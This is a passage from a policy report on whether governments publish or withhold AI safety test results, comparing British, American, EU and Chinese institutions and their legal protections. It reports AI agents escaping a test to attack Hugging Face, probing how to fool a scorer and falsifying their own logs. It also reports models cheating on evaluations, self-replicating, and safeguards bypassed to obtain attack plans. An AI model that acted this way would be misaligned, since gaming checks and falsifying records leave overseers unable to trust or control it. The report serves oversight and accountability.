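Publishing alarming results can also serve the institute's interests, because its case for money and influence depends on ministers believing that advanced AI is dangerous. The National Cyber Security Centre, which issued a warning to British organisations alongside the Zero Energy results, benefits in the same way. The detailed caveats count against deliberate exaggeration, since an agency that mainly wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to mention the router.

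### What Britain has at stake

The British government has tied much of its economic policy to the companies its institute tests. The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, and a note since added to AISI (2024) links to a government announcement about tackling AI risks "to unleash growth". The government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on 14 February, and it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain, much of it in data centres. Microsoft promised £22 billion of this and Google £5 billion.

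Those promises give ministers a reason to avoid offending the companies, but the institute published its most damaging findings after the companies made those promises. Since becoming the AI Security Institute, it has also published work on whether models would sabotage safety research, whether AI will become harder to oversee, and how its red team tests the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and explained that staff read the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating the published scores.

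Google DeepMind is the best test of whether Britain shields its own AI companies from unfavourable findings. Google has owned it since 2014, but its headquarters are in London, and British politicians often treat it as a national success. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expanded its research agreement with the company in December 2025. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had posts devoted to evaluations of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, but none of the post titles or summaries listed there named Gemini, Google's main model.

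The institute certainly tests Gemini. The New York Times reported in May that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, and in October Narayan announced that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Officials protecting DeepMind would explain the missing post, but so would more ordinary reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that set records for hacking in 2026, so those models were the obvious subjects for a public report. Google may have been less willing to let the institute publish, or Gemini's results may be included in studies that compare many models. A standalone report on Argon as detailed as the one on Astra would make favouritism much less likely.

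No known document or named witness shows that ministers buried one of the institute's findings. In one case of ordinary withholding, The New York Times watched the institute's testers get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax and agreed not to name the product, for safety reasons. Naming it could have sent would-be attackers to the weakest target, but withholding the name also spared a company very bad publicity. The institute did name OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, whose safeguards its testers had broken in about six hours to obtain hacking advice.

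### Does the lack of a champion explain it?

The United States published joint reports on Claude and o1 in late 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI were as important to the country as they were in 2026. The change of administration and the arguments over which agency should do the testing therefore explain its later silence better than the presence of national champions does.

Funding also affects how much an institute can publish. Governments have put £360 million behind the British institute, according to The Indian Express, and CAISI has far less. According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. A small team can still find serious faults. In 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about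 half the time. The public learned the details from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A smaller team has less time to turn its findings into a public report.

Canada, Japan and Singapore also have AI safety institutes and no company to rival OpenAI. None of them is known for standalone public reports on frontier models like Britain's on Mythos and Astra. A government without such a company may have one less reason to stay silent, but it still needs skilled staff and access to the models to produce any findings.

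Britain's main weakness is its access to models. According to ITPro, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British testers, the first time it had left them out of pre-release testing. Four weeks earlier, the institute had attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to an Anthropic model. Despite the timing, retaliation seems unlikely, because Anthropic withheld the model from every foreign organisation, and the White House's reported request later that month also covered OpenAI. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift.

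The institute did not become noticeably more cautious. It published the Astra results six days after OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that it had reportedly been unable to test, and it returned to the subject of Mythos 5 in October. But a government without a national AI champion can still lose access to foreign products, even though it has none of its own to protect. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

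Open-weight models avoid this problem because no company can withdraw them. In July the AI Security Institute reported that China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In May, CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's estimate covered five fields and the British one covered only hacking, so the two don't conflict, but the British result was less comfortable for the US government.

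### The European Commission as enforcer and promoter

The European Commission has powers that the British institute lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office does this work, but it must also promote European AI. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

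These two roles can conflict. A harsh finding about Mistral, the French company closest to being a European champion, would hurt a firm that European leaders want to succeed. One about an American model could start a trade dispute, since Trump has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules. Some member states have already put their champions first in lawmaking. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other AI products rely. Mistral was then lobbying against such rules, and Germany had a smaller contender, Aleph Alpha. The dispute was about a law rather than a test result, but it shows how a company can influence what a government considers too cautious.

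Much of what the Commission learns will stay confidential. Companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI send their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, and must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission, but the law protects their trade secrets. The Commission could therefore hold more evidence of misalignment than any other public body in Europe while publishing very little of it.

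The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026. A few months is too little time to tell whether the Commission is slow, cautious or protecting anyone, so its record cannot yet be compared with Britain's.

### What Chinese institutes publish

China's ruling party both controls what the press prints and supports the companies that build AI models. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. Many of the tests concern forbidden political content. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell how well a model did.

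Chinese researchers nevertheless publish alarming findings, some of them about Chinese models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, gave two models the tools of a software agent and told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 created a separate working copy in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 50%. The researchers could have emphasized only the American model. Because the models were following an instruction, the experiment mainly measured what they could do and doesn't prove that they wanted to escape.

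In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a broader study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger, including deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were there for deception or self-replication. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it has an interest in finding enough danger to justify research but not enough to stop development.

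These studies show that the Chinese state permits some research on misalignment, but not what it forbids. Chinese officials could stop a paper before it appears, and a researcher who fears trouble may never write it. In Britain or the United States, a journalist or an opposition politician might reveal that officials had stopped a paper, but people in China have much less freedom to do so. The lack of a known cover-up is therefore much weaker evidence of candor in China than in Britain.

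### The Medicare files

The Australian case was an attack on a government rather than a test by one. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had opened files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In the week of 21 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly confirmed that the agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. His confirmation came 11 to 17 days after OpenAI told the government.

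The delay is understandable because officials needed to fix the flaw before publicising it and to find out whether the non-public files could identify any patients. It was also well within the 30 days that Australian privacy law normally gives an organisation to assess a suspected data breach.

The government also had political reasons to keep the incident quiet for a fortnight. In December 2025 it had dropped plans for new compulsory rules on high-risk AI and published a national plan that relied largely on existing laws. That same month OpenAI announced a partnership to develop a large data centre in Sydney. An OpenAI agent inside a government health system reflected badly on both policies. But the dates fit either explanation, and the evidence for a political motive is only circumstantial. The most useful evidence would be the date technicians fixed the vulnerability. If they finished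 on 12 September, ministers would have much more to explain than if they finished on the 22nd. It would also help to know whether Albanese was volunteering the news or confirming something that others were about to reveal.

### Reports and channels that governments share

Governments have also set up international bodies to assess AI, and some of these give governments more control over the text than others. The International AI Safety Report began with an interim edition in May 2024, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and the British institute coordinated, according to AISI. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report, led by Bengio, decide what goes in.

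Governments approve the summary of each major report by the UN's climate panel line by line, so one determined delegation can weaken a sentence. By contrast, a government that dislikes the AI report can only comment on drafts or decline to back the final version. The United States reportedly did both in 2026, and the report was published anyway. But the report relies mostly on published research, so a government can keep its own test results out of it by not publishing them.

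The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the same limitation. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation, over American opposition. The panel summarises existing research each year and does not cover military AI. It has no laboratory and no right to test models, so it is unlikely to uncover a hidden finding, though it can add authority to a known one.

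The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is meant to be confidential. The American government announced it, along with a continuing dialogue, after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios and Reuters reported. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. The channel could carry warnings that might persuade both countries to slow down, and each side may speak more freely if it knows the other won't publish. But Chinese officials could also learn about a dangerous fault in an American model before American voters do.

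## What protects government testers from political pressure?

UK AISI and CAISI have little legal protection from the governments they serve. Ministers created UK AISI without an Act of Parliament and could close it the same way. According to Transformer, no statute sets out CAISI's duties either, so officials who reportedly told it to stop publishing did not violate any law requiring it to publish. The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal basis, because the AI Act defines the powers it exercises for the European Commission and provides for a separate scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts.

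| What needs protecting | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office and scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's tenure | Custom. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 covers civil service recruitment but gives the director no fixed term | None. No statute creates the post | The Commission can reassign the office's head (EU Staff Regulations). Panel members serve two-year terms (Implementing Regulation 2025/454) |
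| Budget | Ministers allocate it from money Parliament votes each year | Congress votes it each year, with no legal minimum | Part of the Commission's budget, with no minimum in the AI Act |
| Choice of tests | Custom, and agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and presidential policy | The Commission may evaluate models (AI Act, Article 92), and the panel may alert it to risks (Article 90) |
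| Right to publish | Custom. The public can request records (Freedom of Information Act 2000) | Policy (Executive Order 14303). The public can request records (Freedom of Information Act) | No duty to publish evaluations, and a duty to protect confidential information (AI Act, Article 78) |
| Staff who object | Employment Rights Act 1996 and the Civil Service Code | Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 | EU Staff Regulations, Articles 22a to 22c |

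British rules protect government testers better from pressure to falsify findings than from a decision to withhold them. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers. A tester whose manager told her to falsify a failure rate could complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. If the manager withheld her report instead, her complaint would be weaker, because ministers may normally decide what their department publishes. The Employment Rights Act would protect her from dismissal if she disclosed that someone had deliberately concealed a danger to health or safety, unless the disclosure was itself a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act.

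Members of the European panel must not take instructions from anyone, and they can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. But the office does not have to investigate, and nobody has to publish the alert. The office's own staff have one unusual protection when they want to publish something about the EU's work. They must notify the Commission, which then has 30 working days to show that publication would seriously harm the EU's interests. If it does not object in time, they may publish, although the rules on companies' secrets still apply.

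The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but nothing in Transformer's account suggests that the bill would require the centre to publish its findings.

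### Scientific integrity and the "gold standard" order

American science agencies have policies that forbid officials from suppressing or altering findings for political reasons. President Obama ordered most of these policies in 2009, and President Biden strengthened them in 2021. But each agency sets and enforces its own policy.

Executive Order 14303, which Trump signed in May 2025, revoked Biden's memorandum and required agencies to adopt "gold standard science". It lists nine qualities of such science, including being reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. It also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. A CAISI scientist could cite that requirement to argue for releasing a misalignment result.

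A manager could cite the same order against a tester by calling her result irreproducible or overconfident. The order puts a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations and correcting the science. Its nine standards are reasonable, but an appointee who answers to the President is poorly placed to decide whether an awkward finding contains an error. Like most executive orders, this one gives nobody a right to sue.

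### Staff who report censorship

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects federal employees who disclose censorship, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The protection applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the censorship breaks a law, or that it is or will cause something else on a short list, such as an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

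Suppose a manager at CAISI deletes the finding that a model switches off its own log. If hospitals already use the model to adjust drug doses, a tester can point to a specific danger. If the developer has not released the model, she would probably have to argue that the manager abused his authority. That is harder to establish if he says he wanted another replication.

A US government tester who faced retaliation would complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and then perhaps to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to reinstate her. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Office and a member of the Board, and the Board then spent months without enough members to decide appeals. The Whistleblower Protection Act also excludes employees in policy-making posts, and the administration has set out to increase the number of those posts.

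Protection is weakest for people who handle secrets. The 2012 Act does not cover employees of the NSA, the agency with the final say on covered frontier models. Other laws let an NSA tester report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees and forbid her agency to punish her for it. Those laws do not mention censored research, and they leave enforcement mostly to the executive branch. The agency can also end her career by withdrawing her security clearance, and courts have generally refused to review those decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

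A CAISI employee who works on the classified hacking benchmark has a similar problem. The general whistleblower law protects her for taking classified information to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it. The NSA is part of the intelligence community, so she would probably have to go to an inspector general instead. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Using the official route does not guarantee safety either. Thomas Drake took his complaints about an NSA programme to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff years before prosecutors charged him.

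The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect government testers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and two representatives introduced a matching bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report security lapses, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI. This would cover an OpenAI engineer who warned a government tester, but it would not help the tester if superiors then buried the warning. Both bills went to committee, and neither chamber is known to have passed one.

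### The Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has nearly every protection that the AI testers lack. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, after soldiers in Vietnam had received M16 rifles that jammed. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the President to choose the director without regard to party and to tell both houses of Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, may see any Pentagon record the job requires, and can speak to the Defense Secretary without anyone's approval. The director must report to Congress each January and provide a version of the report that can be circulated without restriction. The law also requires the office to have "sufficient" staff.

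In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the testing office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute. He cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work and the change would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, whose tests the office might have criticised.

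The statute could not stop this because it gives no number for "sufficient". Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because Hegseth ended the contract with the institute that ran it. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 the next year, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), although part of the drop came from programmes merging or ending. The cuts were partly reversed. The civilian posts in GAO's staffing table total 30 for June 2025 and 45 for January 2026.

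Congress tried to fix the law in December 2025 by requiring the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office each year and protecting seven of its test programmes until September 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Secretary can waive that protection for a programme by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. The word "enough" also left room for the administration to propose cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, a proposal reported in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*.

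On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's weapons testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* cites a Bloomberg report that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Her legal independence from weapons buyers therefore did not prevent it, whether she agreed with the policy or felt she had no choice.

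The Pentagon said it removed the links because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts from many reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The worry is plausible, since facts that are harmless individually can reveal a pattern together. But foreign intelligence services had had up to 25 years to save copies. The files also stayed on the same website, and anyone with the right address could still open them on 17 August, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has since republished them. Officials seriously worried about the contents would presumably have removed the files too, unless they were careless.

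POGO argues that the removal appears to break a federal law requiring the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. The same section of the U.S. Code weakens that argument because it exempts any information that the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. POGO's article does not mention this exemption. It would be hard to justify applying it to 25 years of reports that the Pentagon had written for the public, but a court might well defer to the Secretary. The separate duty to send Congress an unrestricted version has no such exemption.

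Earlier administrations also tried to limit these reports. The Pentagon kept them off its website after the September 2001 attacks, though anyone could ask for a printed copy. Tom Christie, who then ran the office, later described the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", according to the Center for Public Integrity. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that the office under Biden planned a restricted edition alongside the public one. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring an unrestricted version.

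Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions on 12 August 2026 and asked for answers by 26 August. No reply is public. They wrote that by May the Pentagon had still not given Congress the analysis of the cuts that the law required. An earlier reply, in August 2025, confirmed only that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

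### Which protections survive

Congress cannot directly make an unwilling executive obey such a statute. It has to use its control of money, its investigations or, in the extreme, impeachment, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out. Those tools require a majority with the will and time to use them. The House passed a defence bill in July 2026 with a section on the testing office's deputy directors, but Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, so an unrelated dispute delayed the repair.

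Protections that depend on the executive's own judgement did worst. Hegseth decided how many staff were enough, and he could also decide what the Pentagon had to withhold for national security. Scientific integrity policies have the same weakness, and custom is weaker still because a minister can abandon it without breaking any law. Whistleblower law does somewhat better because a person can eventually use it to get her job back, but the government can usually keep the finding secret in the meantime.

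The protections that held up best gave information to people the executive could not dismiss. GAO works for Congress, so it could count the lost posts and interview the remaining staff. POGO already had the addresses of the reports. Warren and Norcross could also quote the statute, whereas the lawmakers who asked why CAISI had stopped publishing could only appeal to good practice. Even so, the Pentagon blocked the release of GAO's report on the F-35 fighter in the summer of 2026 by marking it as controlled information.

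If Congress copied the 1983 law for CAISI, a hostile administration could obey it and still learn very little. Cutting staff by three-quarters might reduce a test from twenty runs to five, which would miss far more faults, and the testers would have to publish the clean results. The law would therefore also need to set a minimum standard of testing, such as a fixed number of runs for each model.

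### What the UK Statistics Authority does differently

Britain protects its official statistics, which can also embarrass a government, more strongly than its AI testers. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures on matters such as unemployment and prices. The Authority has its own board and reports directly to Parliament instead of through a minister. The monarch appoints its chair for a fixed term, and the Act limits the grounds for dismissal.

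The most useful protection is a release date announced in advance. Statisticians set one for each release, and the professional head of statistics, not a minister, controls the content and timing. Ministers can usually see the figures no more than 24 hours early, and in 2017 the Office for National Statistics ended even that access for its own figures. A minister who dislikes the unemployment rate therefore can't delay its release without people noticing. If UK AISI announced a publication date whenever it began testing a model, a missing report would be much more revealing.

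The UK Statistics Authority can also correct spin. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, publicly accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of misusing official statistics by repeating the claim that leaving the EU would free £350 million a week. In 2020 he told the health secretary that the government seemed to be presenting its COVID-19 testing figures to show as many tests as possible, even if that made the figures harder to understand. The authority could not punish either man, but the letters made news. Nobody has a comparable duty to correct a minister who misdescribes an AI test.

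The model would need changes for AI because misalignment findings, unlike monthly unemployment figures, can turn up on any day and may include instructions for an attack. The Treasury also still controls the authority's budget, so the authority could be starved of funds in much the same way as the Pentagon's office.

### The case against independence

Testers inside government may learn more than independent ones. An intelligence agency will share what it knows about foreign hackers more readily with cleared colleagues than with an outside commission, and developers may trust a government body to keep an unreleased model safe. A statute can give an independent tester the right to see secrets, as the Pentagon's testing director has, but that right can be hard to use. After the 2025 cuts, the director's staff had trouble getting into the secure rooms where they could read classified material.

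Closeness to power can also bring influence. Transformer found that UK AISI, whose chief technology officer was then advising the Prime Minister, seemed to have more influence across its government than CAISI had in Washington. An independent body might publish an excellent report that no minister reads. The Pentagon's office faced a similar problem when it lost most of its senior civilians. According to GAO findings quoted in the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, those civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the officers running weapons programmes.

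The hardest objection to independent testers is that they are less accountable. Voters can remove a minister who hides a danger, but not a tester with a fixed term who exaggerates one to win a bigger budget. Independent bodies can also ignore bad news about themselves. The response rate to Britain's main employment survey fell below 20% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics had to suspend some of its best-known figures. In 2025, a government-commissioned review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, blamed most of the office's problems on its own performance and criticised senior managers for being reluctant to hear difficult news.

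A government could answer much of this objection by making only the publication decision independent. The testers would stay inside government and keep their clearances and access to ministers, and ministers would still decide what to do about a dangerous model. A chief tester with a fixed term would decide what to publish and when, and would explain any errors to a parliamentary committee. But a minister who could no longer stop a report would have more reason to stop the test, so the law would also have to specify which models the testers must examine.

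## Who can publish when a government does not?

Other organisations can learn about a model's faults without a minister's permission. In 2026 the public heard about dangerous or misbehaving AI systems from Congress's auditors, the developers themselves, outside researchers and people who leaked to reporters. But most of these sources depend on someone else for access, and whoever grants it can often limit what they publish.

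### Congress's auditors test four chatbots

GAO answers to Congress, so the President's officials can't tell it to stop publishing. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. They did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO has long used covert tests. *Investigative Operations*, testimony to Congress from 2007, describes investigators who used counterfeit documents to take radioactive material across the northern and southern U.S. borders.

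GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested each chatbot once. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced usable planning information in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's October 2026 report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The investigators checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They judged the plans largely viable, although one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event and some maps were wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

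One success in one test is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would fail, since the true rate could be as low as 3%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's trials were too few to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots with each other, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new, but thought the danger was that a chatbot could assemble a plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

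Anthropic's strongest objection was that GAO had not shown that a chatbot helped more than an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope, so its claim about speed is a judgement. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience.

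The companies also pointed out that GAO had tested older versions. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. Nobody outside the company is known to have verified this. The comparison also favours the newer model, because the investigators had adapted their requests to get past the old safeguards, and a real attacker would adapt to the new ones.

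GAO did not say which chatbot produced which plan, and it withheld the prompts. Kevin Walsh, one of the GAO directors responsible, said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November, after the midterm elections. Its rules let the member of Congress who requested a report delay publication for up to 30 days, which would explain most of the gap. Democratic senator Maggie Hassan, who requested this report, wants new AI safety laws, so she had little obvious reason to keep alarming results from voters.

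This was a test of misuse. GAO could test commercial AI agents for misalignment in a similar way, but a covert tester can only use products already on sale and can't read the developer's internal records.

### What developers disclose

Much of the public evidence of misalignment comes from developers, because they have the relevant records. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or national security. They include most other details in a system card voluntarily.

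OpenAI had less choice about its largest disclosure of 2026. In July its agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

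Executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published its own account first, on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report followed on 26 August and included embarrassing facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI also admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

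However, the report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which critics would need to judge how far OpenAI had invited the behaviour. It's also unclear what OpenAI would have disclosed if nobody had noticed the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so keeping quiet would have been very risky for OpenAI.

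### Outside researchers, on the company's terms

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

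The researchers also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. The usual explanation had been that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to generate those. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. Some also experimented with falsifying those records, and the researchers found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. This is more worrying than stolen answers, because testers rely on such records to find out what a model did.

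OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the researchers' private report contained more than 100. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the break-in was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

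The researchers had only six days in OpenAI's offices, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

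The report opens with a useful safeguard, a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had insisted on cutting an important finding without acknowledgement, the researchers could have changed that statement. Government testers could include a similar statement when officials edit their reports.

Outside researchers can also collect evidence before an incident makes the news. In May 2026 METR published a study of 44 cases in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The study provided direct evidence of misalignment a month before officials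 reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Outside evaluators may soon get better access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company all year would not have to understand a huge incident in six days. But the public will benefit only if the evaluators' contracts let them publish bad news and the company can't replace them for doing so.

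### State officials and anonymous sources

States can require companies to report incidents even if Washington doesn't. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research group, says it is far from clear that the attack on Hugging Face qualified. California's definition includes loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents falsifying their own records met that standard.

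A report to a state may not reach the public either. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries. Illinois will add independent audits from 2028, which could uncover faults that a developer has missed or played down. How much the public learns from the audits will depend on what the developer has to publish. Congress could override all these state laws.

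Leaks have revealed at least one finding that the American government had classified. In November 2024 the NSA secretly reviewed several AI models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. People familiar with the review described it to a reporter more than a year later, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The finding reportedly deterred parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Yet the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future" and called its maker, xAI, one of America's "national champion" AI companies.

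The government was about to use the product and openly favoured the company, so it had several of the motives for silence. It also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, because details of the weaknesses could have helped an attacker. The account relies on anonymous sources and leaves unclear whether the concerns involved misalignment.

Reporters can sometimes find out about a government test without a leak. In 2025, FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok* described tests by the General Services Administration, which buys products for federal agencies. The article relied partly on code that the agency's staff had posted publicly, which showed what the agency might be testing for but not the results.

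### Who published first?

Six findings about faulty or misbehaving AI systems that became public in 2026 show how much depended on sources outside the American government.

| Finding | Who made it public first | Delay | Did a government have it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, which named its own models | Five days after the attack peaked for the break-in; one day after OpenAI found evidence for the cause | Law enforcement had a report of the break-in by 16 July, but is not known to have had the cause |
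| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic | Discovery date unclear; the tests went back to April | None known |
| Agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people and organisations | UK AISI | Seven days | Yes, Britain |
| GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its permitted scope in a simulation | The news site Forkast, then UK AISI in full | At least four days for the first report and 25 for the full one | Yes, Britain |
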